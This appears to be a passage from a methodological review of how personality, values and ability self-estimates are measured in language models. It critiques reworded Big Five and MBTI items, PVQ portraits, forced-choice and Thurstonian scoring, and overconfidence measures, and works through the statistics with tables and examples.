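Wang and colleagues justify the similarity version with social comparison theory, which holds that people who are unsure of themselves learn what they are like by comparing themselves with others. They justify the accuracy version with self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their character from watching what they do. All three rewordings are based on a theory by the psychologists Mischel and Shoda, who described personality as a set of "if... then" patterns, such as "if this person is under stress, then they become anxious."

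None of these theories fits the items very well. Comparing oneself with a real person adds information because the respondent can compare that person's behaviour with their own. The imagined person has only one known property, so resembling someone known only to lack imagination just means lacking imagination. The accuracy version gives a verdict without any behaviour to observe, and a model in a fresh session has no record of its past behaviour to consult. Mischel and Shoda's "if" refers to a situation, whereas the "if" in the similarity item only introduces a person.

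The frequency version is a narrow form of sentence completion, because the researcher picks the trait and the model chooses only among five adverbs. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues give a more open example, "In a team, I ___", which the model can complete by mentioning leadership, worry or anything else.

Other researchers classify these formats differently. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) uses the instruction to rate how accurately a statement "describes you" as its prompt for ordinary self-report. The similarity version resembles an older test, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which describes people by what matters to them and asks the respondent how much each one is "like you". *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the PVQ with traditional self-report, while *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, a study of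 people, calls it a self-report instrument. Both descriptions are defensible, because the respondent never endorses a sentence that begins with "I", but what the answer will imply is obvious. A model that tends to present itself as imaginative can rate itself very unlike an unimaginative person just as easily as it can deny being one.

### Sixty people, two weeks apart

The human respondents were 18 to 30 years old and had at least a bachelor's degree. Half were extraverts and half introverts, according to an earlier MBTI test. Each person completed all seven questionnaires (four versions of the BFI-2 and three of the MBTI) within one day, and again two weeks later. Correlations between the two occasions ranged from 0.716 to 0.931. The reworded versions were about as stable as the originals.

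Wang and colleagues measured agreement between wordings with the intraclass correlation, which compares differences between respondents with inconsistency within each respondent. For a single questionnaire, it ranged from 0.881 for agreeableness to 0.938 for the MBTI's sensing–intuition scale. These values are high, but respondents answered 519 items in one day, many of them near-repeats, and could have remembered their earlier answers.

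There are several kinds of intraclass correlation. The paper first announces a type that checks whether scores are equal, but its account of the analysis describes one that checks only whether respondents keep their relative positions. The published numbers match the second description. For *k* wordings, the formula is

ICC = (*F* − 1)/(*F* + *k* − 1),

where *F* is the variation between respondents divided by the variation that remains after removing each respondent's average and each wording's average. For extraversion, *F* is 43.9 and *k* is 4, which gives 0.915, as published. If the similarity wording had raised everyone's score by five points, *F* and the correlation would have stayed the same. Yet when a model's average moves by five points between wordings, Wang and colleagues count it as inconsistency. They report no average scores for people on each wording, so it is unclear whether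 people's scores moved too.

### Repeated runs are not a retest

The models were ChatGLM3-6B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, all of which developers have since replaced. The paper lists DeepSeek as "V3/R1", two related models that it does not separate. Each model completed every questionnaire 100 times, with a short instruction to reply with only an option number. Testing the study's hypothesis required a correlation between runs to compare with the correlation for people, but the paper instead reports the mean and variance of each model's 100 scores.

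On the direct BFI-2, the variance ranged from 1.4 for GPT-4o's conscientiousness to 11.9 for Llama's neuroticism. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are much less stable than people, whose individual variance they describe as close to zero. But a test-retest correlation of 0.9 does not imply a variance close to zero. The variance within a person is roughly the variance between people multiplied by one minus the correlation. If people's extraversion scores had a standard deviation of 8 points on the 12-to-60 scale, the observed correlation of 0.889 would give a variance within a person of 64 × 0.111, or 7.1. This is more than the variance of three of the four models on the same trait (5.1, 5.1 and 5.9) and less than Llama's 10.6.

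The human statistics can also be estimated for the models from their published means and variances. The four models' average extraversion scores on the direct version have a variance of 21.2, and the variance between runs of the same model averages 6.6. Two runs should therefore correlate at about 21.2/(21.2 + 6.6) = 0.76 across models. The last column below applies the formula for agreement between wordings, treating each model as a respondent who answers each version once.

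| Trait | People, two weeks apart | Models, run to run | People, across wordings | Models, across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.889 | 0.76 | 0.915 | 0.67 |
| Agreeableness | 0.764 | 0.95 | 0.881 | 0.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.837 | 0.96 | 0.921 | 0.82 |
| Neuroticism | 0.903 | 0.93 | 0.909 | 0.91 |
| Openness | 0.863 | 0.87 | 0.927 | 0.81 |

By this measure, the models are at least as stable as people on every trait except extraversion. Across wordings, they match people on agreeableness and neuroticism and fall behind on the other three. The model figures are rough because they come from only four respondents, which split into two groups. GPT-4o and DeepSeek have flattering scores on most traits, while the two small models score near the middle of the scale. The large gap between the groups keeps the correlations high even when models within a group change places.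 For example, ChatGLM scores higher than Llama on conscientiousness in the direct version (38.6 to 35.5), but lower in the similarity version (36.9 to 43.3). The study's claim of lower stability therefore depends on the choice of statistic, though the table doesn't show that models have stable traits.

Wang and colleagues also find that larger models are more stable than smaller ones. The limits of the scale explain at least part of this. DeepSeek's agreeableness averages 57.9 out of a possible 60, so its scores can't vary much above that. Extraversion is a fairer comparison because no model scores close to either end of the scale. The variance in extraversion is 5.1 for GPT-4o, 5.9 for DeepSeek and 5.1 for ChatGLM, and only Llama stands out.

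The spread between runs also depends on how the researcher samples the output. At a temperature of zero, most of it would disappear, and every model would look more consistent than any person. The researchers report fixing the random seeds, but identical input and an effective seed would normally produce the same answers each time, so something else must have varied.

Wang and colleagues use these results to develop a theory in which a model's personality is a distribution of scores instead of a fixed level. Describing a model by the spread of its scores as well as their average is sensible, but the evidence that the distribution is normal is circular. They took ChatGLM's mean and standard deviation for extraversion, used a spreadsheet to draw the normal curve with those values, and then observed that the results looked normal.

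### What the similarity wording did to the scores

Comparing the models' averages on the direct and similarity versions of the BFI-2 avoids most of these problems. Each trait is scored from 12 to 60, with a midpoint of 36.

| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 37.87 → 37.74 | 38.25 → 37.40 | 38.58 → 36.85 | 33.88 → 33.54 | 39.51 → 39.36 |
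| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.74 → 39.47 | 40.72 → 45.82 | 35.48 → 43.33 | 34.48 → 30.78 | 42.09 → 45.08 |
| GPT-4o | 40.29 → 38.26 | 57.05 → 52.05 | 55.12 → 52.35 | 18.42 → 18.02 | 50.17 → 49.89 |
| DeepSeek | 46.40 → 47.62 | 57.93 → 59.13 | 56.42 → 58.74 | 18.35 → 17.00 | 51.52 → 53.32 |

Llama's conscientiousness rises by 7.85 points, an average of about two thirds of a step on each of the twelve items. With 100 runs per version, a change that large cannot be due to chance. Even DeepSeek's rise of 1.2 points in agreeableness is about seven times its standard error, though it amounts to only a tenth of a step per item.

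Wang and colleagues favour indirect measurement partly because it reduces socially desirable responding in people, but it did not do so consistently in these models. Under the similarity wording, Llama's and DeepSeek's scores became more flattering on all five traits, with higher extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness and lower neuroticism. GPT-4o's scores became less flattering on every trait except neuroticism, which barely changed. ChatGLM's scores hardly changed, so no single correction could convert direct scores into similarity scores for all four models.

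### When the middle of the scale means nothing

The small models' scores should also be read with care. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, which used the BFI-2 with people, reports that half the items for each trait are forward-keyed and half are reverse-keyed, so response bias cancels out. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* counts this as a strength of the questionnaire. But it also means that a model that ignores what the items say will score 36 whichever answer it favours, and so look like one with a moderate personality.

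The cancelling is only approximate. *Measuring single constructs by single items* points out that it requires indiscriminate agreement to be equally strong for both kinds of item, which is unlikely when many reverse-keyed items contain a negation. A model that ignores the content could therefore still score 38 or 34.

All ten direct scores for the two small models lie between 33.9 and 42.1. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGLM's answers on the BFI-2 mostly fell on one or two neighbouring options, as might happen if a model's answers barely depended on the items. Llama's conscientiousness score of 35.48 might then mean that the direct wording measured nothing, and the rise to 43.33 might mean that the similarity wording made its answers depend somewhat on the items. If so, the similarity wording would be an improvement for Llama. But it might instead have pushed Llama towards flattering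 answers, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

Item-level answers would help. A moderately conscientious respondent should answer opposing items roughly neutrally, or answer consistently high on some aspects of the trait and low on others, rather than agree with conflicting items. Internal consistency would also help. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, people used the BFI-2 to rate someone in a video, and the alphas for the five traits were 0.78 to 0.88 for careful respondents and 0.39 to 0.65 for partially careless ones.

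The MBTI gives a more direct test of random answering, because each item has only two options. A respondent who tosses a coin for each of *n* items will average *n*/2, with a variance of *n*/4. This is also the largest variance possible if the answers are independent. The table assumes each item adds one point towards the same end of its scale, which fits the range of published scores.

| MBTI scale | Items | Coin tosses: mean (variance) | Llama, direct: mean | Llama, similarity: mean | Llama, accuracy: mean (variance) |
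|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–introversion | 21 | 10.5 (5.25) | 9.58 | 13.77 | 11.15 (5.07) |
| Sensing–intuition | 27 | 13.5 (6.75) | 13.86 | 11.95 | 13.07 (6.52) |
| Thinking–feeling | 23 | 11.5 (5.75) | 10.73 | 12.73 | 12.00 (5.37) |
| Judging–perceiving | 22 | 11.0 (5.50) | 13.92 | 9.97 | 10.97 (5.31) |

On the accuracy version, Llama's averages are all within 0.7 of a point of what a coin toss would give, and the variances are 93–97% of the maximum. The similarity version produces scores on the opposite side of the midpoint from the direct version on all four scales, so using the midpoints to assign Llama a personality type would reverse every letter, just because the items described two people. Llama also sometimes chose a nonexistent option C until the researchers changed the prompt.

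DeepSeek averaged 18.7, 19.8 and 20.1 out of 22 on the judging–perceiving scale across the three versions, so it was clearly not answering at random. But its thinking–feeling score rose from 12.0 on the direct version to 14.8 on the similarity version and 16.2 on the accuracy version. A model can thus respond to the content in every version and still give different answers from one version to another.

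### What could have caused the changes

ChatGLM's largest changes were on the accuracy version of the BFI-2, where its scores fell by between 3 and 7 points on all five traits, including neuroticism. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGLM often refused to answer this version and that the refusals lowered its scores, so the missing answers evidently added little or nothing to the totals. Two unanswered items out of twelve would lower a score by about 7 points. Later, however, they cite the same 7-point fall in extraversion as possible evidence that the model misunderstood the question. Averaging only the items that the model answered would have separated the effect of refusals from changes in its ratings.

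For the other models, the cause is hard to identify because the versions differed in question, instructions and answer labels all at once. GPT-4o's lower agreeableness on the similarity version could come from comparing itself with a person, or from the labels, if it treats "very similar" as a stronger claim than "strongly agree" and so chooses "somewhat similar". A preference for milder labels should pull every score towards 36. This fits GPT-4o's agreeableness and conscientiousness, but its neuroticism fell slightly from 18.4 when it should have risen. Researchers could separate these explanations by combining the old question with the new labels and the new question with the old ones.

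The frequency version has the same problem. GPT-4o's conscientiousness score fell from 55.1 on the direct version to 48.7, while Llama's rose from 35.5 to 45.8. GPT-4o may avoid the word "always", or it may interpret "I often am" differently from "I am". Negative items are also awkward in this format. To report a good imagination, the model has to answer that it is "never" a person who "lacks" one, a double negative.

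Even a cleaner experiment would show why the scores differ but not which is right. Llama's correct conscientiousness score could be called 35 or 43 only if one of them better predicted something outside the questionnaire, such as whether the model finishes a tedious task. Wang and colleagues collected no such evidence. *Strangers to Themselves* did, for other formats. The forced choices that predicted behaviour better than direct self-report averaged 0.22 on its measure, against 0.04 for direct self-report.

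### Portraits of values

Most other uses of similarity judgements with models concern values instead of personality traits, and rely on the PVQ. Its portraits are slightly less direct than the Tianjin items, which include the trait adjective in the question. For example, one portrait used to measure self-direction includes the words "thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him". It does not name the value, so the respondent has to recognise it.

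The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items to cancel a general tendency to claim resemblance, because its portraits describe only people who hold a value, never people who lack it. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, a study of people, instead subtracts each respondent's average rating over all the portraits. A respondent who rates kindness at 5 and power at 3, with an overall average of 4, then gets the same result as one who rates them at 4 and 2, with an overall average of 3. A literal-minded model might call itself unlike everyone described because it is not a person, and subtracting its average would remove that effect too. However, the adjusted scores show only which values a model ranks higher, not how strongly it holds any of them.

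The six answer labels in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", but they are lopsided because four of them express some degree of likeness. A model that chose at random would average 3.5, between "a little like me" and "somewhat like me", and would appear to hold every value mildly. The questionnaire also has male and female versions, which researchers match to the respondent's gender. A model has no obvious match, so a careful study would use both versions and check whether the scores differ.

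*Value Portrait* (2025) replaces the described person with a reply. The model reads a message or dilemma, some taken from real chatbot conversations and an advice column, followed by a possible response. It then rates how similar the response is to its "own thoughts". This is much less direct than the Tianjin items, because the model reacts to something a person might say. The method still assumes that the model has thoughts to compare, and a model might rate a reply as similar because it is well written. The benchmark has three versions of the prompt, so researchers can at least check whether a result holds when the wording changes.

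All these formats compare the model with an individual or a single reply. None compares it with a group such as "most people" or "other AI models". Group comparisons appear mainly in studies of ability.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) comes closest to providing the outside evidence that the Tianjin study lacks. It combines the 40-item PVQ with other measures, including a game in which respondents weigh their own payoff against a contribution to charity. If similarity judgements are valid, a model that rates itself as similar to generous people should also give more to charity. But the models in this study simulate people with values that the researchers induced, so a match would show that they can play a character consistently, not that a model with no assigned character describes itself more accurately when it compares itself with someone else.

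## Choosing between equally desirable statements

A model that rates its similarity to described people can rate itself as very similar to every admirable one. A forced choice prevents this by making the model pick which of two statements fits it better, such as "I finish what I start" or "I enjoy talking to strangers". If the statements are equally desirable, a bias toward desirable answers favors neither, so the choice is more likely to reflect the model's traits.

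*A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) lists three kinds of forced-choice test, in which respondents pick the statement that fits best, rank all the statements in a block, or choose the ones that fit most and least. In a graded forced choice, respondents also say how much better one statement fits, usually on a seven-point scale. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) used the graded version with language models, citing research on people in which it was about as valid as the ungraded version and more reliable. The middle of the scale usually means "about the same", so respondents don't strictly have to prefer one statement.

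### Why counting choices gives a fixed total

The simplest way to score a forced choice is to give one point to the trait the chosen statement measures. On a test with 30 pairs, every respondent gets 30 points in total, so nobody can score high on every trait. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning each one is relative to the respondent's other scores.

Suppose one model is very conscientious and nearly as sociable, while another is careless and even less sociable. If each repeatedly has to choose between a conscientious statement and a sociable one, both may choose the conscientious statement every time and receive identical scores, although the first model has more of both traits. The scores reflect only the relative strength of the two traits within each model, so they don't show which model is more conscientious or more sociable.

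The fixed total also distorts statistics. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* summarises the problems, which Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) describe in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*. With *k* traits, the average correlation between scores is −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.25 for the Big Five, even if the traits tend to go together. The scores' covariances with any outside measure add up to zero, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to check the scores against behaviour. If conscientiousness predicts that a model will finish a tedious task, some other trait must appear to predict that it won't.

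### Six models rank statements about themselves

The first forced-choice test of models' Big Five traits was scored by counting. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted the 120 statements of the IPIP-NEO-120 into blocks of three, with each statement in a block describing a different trait. Six models had rated the statements' desirability from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept the median ratings within each block no more than two points apart. They built five tests this way, so that each statement was compared with different ones across the tests.

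The same six models, which included Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, then ranked the three statements in each block by similarity to their "nature as an AI". They had no assigned persona, so the scores concern their default self-descriptions. The first-ranked statement earned 1 point, the second 0 and the third −1, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed statements. Every model received each block in all six possible statement orders.

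Li and colleagues conclude that forced choice captures differences between models better than Likert items do, and that temperature affects it less. Their results only weakly support these claims. Conscientiousness and agreeableness had nearly the same scores on the Likert items, but conscientiousness came out well ahead in the rankings for most models. Extraversion, which was low or moderate on the Likert items, fell much lower. The researchers suggest that the lower extraversion scores are closer to the models' intrinsic characteristics, since a model has no real social needs. But a ranking records only the order of the statements. If conscientious statements always fit a model very slightly better than the others, they always rank first, and the trait ranked last loses a point however well it fits. The scoring alone could therefore widen the gaps between a model's traits. The clearest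 comparison between models is evidence against the first claim, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores differed from the other models' on the Likert items but were more like them in the rankings.

The researchers varied temperature from 0 to 1 only in the forced-choice test, so they could not compare its effect there with its effect on Likert scores. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 changed little, but those of GLM-4-9B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o varied markedly at temperatures above 0.7. Each statement's score was also an average over 30 rankings (six orders in five tests), which would reduce variation in any format.

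Each column of the study's consistency figures measures something different, so the advantage that forced choice appears to have here too may not be real. The last column gives the Likert index converted into the response bias defined earlier.

| Model | Consistency of rankings | Consistency of Likert ratings | Average size of response bias implied by the Likert figure, in points on a 7-point scale |
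|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.824 | 0.333 | 2.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.784 | 0.853 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.858 | 0.777 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.733 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 0.668 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 0.701 | 1.0 |

For rankings, the index is the share of the six presentations in which the model put two statements from a block in the order it used more often. A model that ranked by position alone would score 0.5, and one that ranked at random would average about 0.66. The observed scores of 0.78 to 0.93 show that the models responded mostly to the content of the statements, but they may have been responding to how desirable the statements were. Because desirability differed by up to two points, a model that always put the most desirable statement first would look highly consistent.

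The Likert index instead compares the average for forward-keyed items with the recoded average for reverse-keyed ones. The gap is twice the response bias, *b*, so the index equals 1 − 2|*b*|/7. Part of the bias may come from the prompt, because an AI can reasonably say that it is unlike both someone who loves parties and someone who avoids crowds. In a forced choice, the model still has to rank such statements. Li and colleagues repeated the request whenever a model gave no valid ranking, and they acknowledge that this may have made the answers less authentic.

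### Scoring the difference between two statements

In *Item response modeling of forced-choice questionnaires*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares proposed a way to avoid fixed totals. The researcher estimates which trait levels would make a respondent's whole set of answers most plausible, instead of counting choices. The method belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that relate each answer to the respondent's traits and to properties of the item. This version is called Thurstonian because it builds on L. L. Thurstone's account of how people compare options.

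In the form that Okada and colleagues use, every statement has a utility, *μ*, which represents how well it fits the respondent:

*μ* = *aθ*

The respondent's trait level is *θ*, with 0 as the average. The statement's discrimination, *a*, describes how strongly its fit depends on the trait, and it is negative for a reverse-keyed statement. The answer depends on the difference between the utilities of the right-hand and left-hand statements:

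*η* = (*μ*<sub>R</sub> − *μ*<sub>L</sub>)/√2

On a graded scale from 1 (left much more accurate) to 7 (right much more accurate), the probability of an answer of at least *k* is

P(*Y* ≥ *k*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*η* − *κ*)</sup>),

where *κ* is a threshold for that answer. Each pair has six thresholds, estimated from the data. A plain choice between two statements has only one.

Suppose the left-hand statement is "I finish what I start", with a discrimination of 1.2, and the right-hand one is "I enjoy talking to strangers", with a discrimination of 0.8. For a respondent who scores 0.5 on conscientiousness and 1.5 on extraversion, the utilities are 0.6 and 1.2. The difference is 0.6, so *η* is 0.42, and with a threshold of zero the respondent picks the right-hand statement 60% of the time.

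Now suppose the respondent wants to make a good impression, and this adds something to each utility.

| Situation | Utility of left statement | Utility of right statement | Chance of picking right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wish to impress | 0.6 | 1.2 | 60% |
| Both statements gain 2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 60% |
| Left gains 2, right gains 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 43% |

An equal boost to both statements cancels out when the scorer subtracts one utility from the other, but an unequal boost changes the answer and is scored as a difference in traits. On a Likert item, even an equal boost has an effect. If the threshold for calling the right-hand statement accurate is 1, adding 2 to its utility raises the chance of that answer from 55% to 90%.

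The formula assumes that the stronger a respondent's trait is, the better a statement fits them. *Study Protocol on Intentional Distortion in Personality Assessment* notes that statements from the International Personality Item Pool, the source of both studies' items, are written with this assumption in mind. A statement such as "I enjoy an occasional party" would violate it, because very sociable people would find it too weak to describe them.

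### Thirty matched pairs

Okada and colleagues built a graded forced-choice test on this principle. They started with 100 Big Five statements, dropped two about voting, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate, from 1 to 9, how desirable each characteristic was for an adult. Each model rated every statement 30 times. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs from 60 different statements, making the gaps in desirability as small as possible. Each trait appeared in 12 pairs, and every combination of two traits appeared three times. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03.

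| One statement | Desirability | The other statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (neuroticism, reversed) | 9.00 |
| Make plans and stick to them (conscientiousness) | 8.75 | Cheer people up (extraversion) | 8.68 |
| Am the life of the party (extraversion) | 6.47 | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy (openness) | 6.45 |
| Keep in the background (extraversion, reversed) | 4.70 | Do not like poetry (openness, reversed) | 4.63 |
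| Cut others to pieces (agreeableness, reversed) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (neuroticism) | 1.02 |

Nine models took the test in December 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. Each played 50 invented people. The researchers drew each person's trait levels at random, using the correlations between traits found in humans, and described each level in a sentence of adjectives modified by words such as "extremely" or "a bit". They then prompted the model to answer as that person would.

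Each invented person answered the 60 statements on a seven-point Likert scale and the 30 pairs on the graded scale, both when told to be honest and when told to make a good impression. Psychologists have long used this pair of instructions with people. Only the instruction changes between the two runs, so the researcher can measure distortion without knowing the respondent's true traits. Okada and colleagues added known profiles to check that the test still measured something, because a test that always gave the same score would also show no distortion.

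As the earlier section reported, every model shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits when answering Likert items. With matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, though some models still shifted noticeably. The shifts shrank most for the models that had shifted most on the Likert items. Larger models sometimes shifted less on the pairs than smaller ones from the same company.

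Okada and colleagues treat shifts of up to 0.2 standard deviations of the individual changes as negligible and shifts above 0.5 as a reason to avoid the format. By that standard, most models' overall shifts on the pairs were negligible or moderate, while the Likert shifts were mostly above 0.5.

However, the forced-choice scores often recovered the assigned profiles less accurately than the Likert scores did. Okada and colleagues measured recovery by correlating the assigned traits with the scores from the honest run. Most of the forced-choice correlations were still at least 0.50, which the researchers consider acceptable, and some reached 0.70, their threshold for strong recovery.

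The paired form also collected half as many answers, 30 instead of 60. Okada and colleagues note that this may have hurt its results on recovery. The smaller number may also have made the form look more resistant to faking, because fewer answers make each score noisier. The noise increases the spread of the changes, and the measured shift is divided by that spread, so it looks smaller. If all the spread were noise, halving the answers would reduce the measured shift by about 30%. That could not turn a large shift into one near zero, but a fair comparison would use equal numbers of answers.

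The average shift can also miss some kinds of distortion. Suppose a model told to make a good impression answered "about the same" to every pair. The scores of careful and careless characters would both move towards the middle, and these movements would roughly cancel out, leaving an average shift near zero even though the answers no longer described the characters. Recovery in the good-impression run would reveal this, but the paper's main comparison of the two formats uses recovery from the honest run only.

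### What matched pairs cannot detect

Thurstonian scoring removes the fixed total only if some answers depend on a respondent's overall trait level. A choice between two forward-keyed statements with equal discriminations depends only on the difference between two traits. If one statement is reverse-keyed, as in "I finish what I start" against "I keep to myself", the choice depends on the sum of conscientiousness and extraversion, which indicates the overall level. But the first statement is much more flattering, so a respondent who wants to impress will choose it. Pairs with opposite keying would solve the fixed-total problem, but they are usually the hardest to match for desirability.

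In *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) examined this with simulations. When all the statements were keyed in the same direction, even Thurstonian scores remained partly ipsative, and measuring as many as 30 traits did not prevent this. The scores were also not reliable enough in most conditions that resembled practical testing.

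Okada and colleagues tried to avoid this by requiring at least 40% of the pairs to have opposite keying. Twelve of the 30 pairs do, but all twelve include a neuroticism statement. Because high neuroticism is undesirable, an opposite-keyed pair such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" is still two desirable statements. Rescoring neuroticism as emotional stability gives both statements in every pair the same keying. Sixteen pairs then describe two desirable tendencies, and 14 describe two undesirable ones.

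A rise of the same amount, *c*, in all five desirable traits would therefore change the difference in a pair by only *c*(*a*<sub>R</sub> − *a*<sub>L</sub>)/√2, or its negative if both statements are undesirable. If the two discriminations are equal, the difference does not change. An instruction to make a good impression tends to produce this kind of general rise, which has little effect on the answers. A real difference between models would be hidden in the same way, so a model that was kinder, calmer and more careful than another by the same amount on each trait would give much the same answers.

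This limit may also explain some of the loss in recovery. Among the invented people, as among real ones, desirable traits tended to go together, with an average correlation of 0.31. A test that measured every difference between a person's traits perfectly, but gave no information about their overall level, would correlate with the assigned traits at only about √(0.8 × (1 − 0.31)) = 0.74. Unequal discriminations provide some information about the level, so 0.74 is not a strict limit for this test. Doubling the number of pairs would not remove the problem if the new pairs were built the same way.

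Matched pairs are therefore better for finding which of a model's good qualities is most prominent than for finding which model is best overall. Comparing overall levels between models would require other evidence, or some opposite-keyed pairs whose statements are equally attractive.

### Are the statements equally desirable to a model?

The two models' desirability ratings correlated at 0.99. This agreement does not make them independent judges, since both models also took the test and could share the same misconceptions. To compare the models with people, Okada and colleagues had them rate 100 trait adjectives that people had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.95.

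This is strong agreement, but matching pairs to within 0.18 of a point requires even closer agreement. The ratings of the selected statements have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If the correlation for statements were also 0.95, the typical error in predicting a human rating from a model's would be about 2.9 × √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.9 of a point. Many pairs with identical model ratings might therefore seem unequal to people.

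The scale can also hide differences between statements rated near its ends. "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself" both received nearly the lowest possible rating, but an assistant trained to avoid harm may be much more willing to admit to the second. The raters also judged what is desirable in an adult, and an assistant may have different priorities. "Am exacting in my work" (7.92) and "Have a rich vocabulary" (7.80) are nearly equal for a person, but a model trained to be accurate might treat the first as more important. The results suggest that such mismatches did not produce large average shifts while the models were playing people, but they could matter more when a model answers as itself. Researchers could check this by asking for ratings of what is desirable in an AI assistant.

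### Left, right and habit

A model's preference for one side could also affect its answers. Okada and colleagues randomised which statement appeared on the left, so such a preference would not consistently favour one trait. But they did not report showing each pair in both orders to the same invented person, which would have shown how often a model chose by position instead of content.

Balancing positions can make a model's habit of choosing the same position harder to see in the final score. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) examined choices between two values, with each value labelled "A" half the time and "B" the other half. A model that always answers "A" then chooses each value half the time and appears to have no preference. The paper recommends reporting how often each model's answers are locked to a position, and not interpreting an apparently moderate preference until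 the researcher has ruled out this locking.

In the study by Okada and colleagues, a model that always chose the left side would have given the same answers under both instructions, so it would have appeared not to fake. It would also have failed to recover the assigned profiles. Correlations of 0.50 or more rule out the possibility that most of the models always chose one side, but not that they had a weaker preference for it. The rankings that Li and colleagues collected provide a better check because every block appeared in all six orders.

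### Playing a character and describing oneself

The largest gap in the evidence is that Okada and colleagues assigned every profile. Good recovery therefore shows that a model can turn a list of adjectives into matching answers, but not that it describes itself accurately without a character to play. Recovery can also suffer if a model plays unpleasant characters unconvincingly. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) cites a benchmark of 8,000 items on which prompting had limited success in eliciting undesirable traits such as psychopathy.

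Studies that assign characters to a model may also understate how much the response format matters. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios. It chose one of three ways to manage the emotions the character showed, and in a parallel run it rated how likely each one was. Every significant association between a trait and a strategy kept its direction when the format changed. However, these characters came with detailed instructions and had no reason to impress anyone. When a model describes itself, it has no profile to follow, and the researcher doesn't already know the correct answer.

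Li and colleagues did ask models about themselves, but they matched the statements more loosely and scored the answers by counting. Neither study gave closely matched pairs to a model without a persona, under both instructions, and then checked the answers against the model's behaviour. A small shift between the two runs would suggest the answers are hard to inflate on request. Only the behaviour could show whether a model that puts "finish what I start" ahead of "enjoy talking to strangers" is more diligent than sociable.

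## Comparing the model's ability with that of people and other models

Ability is the easiest part of a model's self-description to check, because researchers can count how many chemistry questions it gets right but have no answer key for how sociable it is. A researcher asks the model to predict how well it will do, or to compare itself with a reference group of people or other models, and then subtracts the measured result from the model's estimate. Checking a comparison requires true scores for both the model and the group, and several studies have only the model's.

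### Overestimation and overplacement

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate two errors that researchers had often treated as one. Respondents overestimate themselves if they expect a higher score than they get. They overplace themselves if the lead they believe they have over others is larger than their real lead:

overestimation = believed own score − actual own score

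overplacement = (believed own score − believed score of others) − (actual own score − actual score of others)

Suppose a model predicts that it will answer 80% of a set of questions correctly and that other models will answer 60%. It actually answers 70%, and the others answer 65%. The model overestimates itself by 10 points. It also overplaces itself by 15 points, because it predicted a 20-point lead and has a 5-point lead. Ten of those 15 points come from overestimating itself and five from underestimating the others. A model that overestimated both itself and the others by 10 points would not overplace itself.

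In people, the two errors often go in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their score but believe they did better. Moore and Healy cite a study in which the average student estimated only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on Amazon plants.

Their explanation doesn't require vanity or modesty. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so both estimates stay close to what they expected beforehand, and the estimate for others stays closer. In their mathematical version, a score is the general easiness of the quiz plus the respondent's own skill or luck, and the respondent has only a noisy impression of the total. Call the variances of these three parts *v*<sub>S</sub> (easiness), *v*<sub>L</sub> (individual differences) and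 *v*<sub>E</sub> (noise). The best estimate of one's own score then moves (*v*<sub>S</sub> + *v*<sub>L</sub>)/(*v*<sub>S</sub> + *v*<sub>L</sub> + *v*<sub>E</sub>) of the way from the prior expectation to the impression. The best estimate of someone else's score moves only *v*<sub>S</sub>/(*v*<sub>S</sub> + *v*<sub>L</sub> + *v*<sub>E</sub>) of the way. (The article prints the smaller fraction in its formula for one's own score, but its assumptions imply the larger one.)

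If the three variances are equal, the fractions are two thirds and one third. The table shows an average respondent who expected 50% before the quiz.

| Quiz | True score, self and others | Estimate for self | Estimate for others | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 40% | +10 | −10 |
| Easy | 80% | 70% | 60% | −10 | +10 |

This respondent reasons soundly and still makes both errors. A model that overplaces itself on an easy benchmark may therefore have no general tendency to rate itself above others, and a researcher needs both easy and hard questions to test whether it does.

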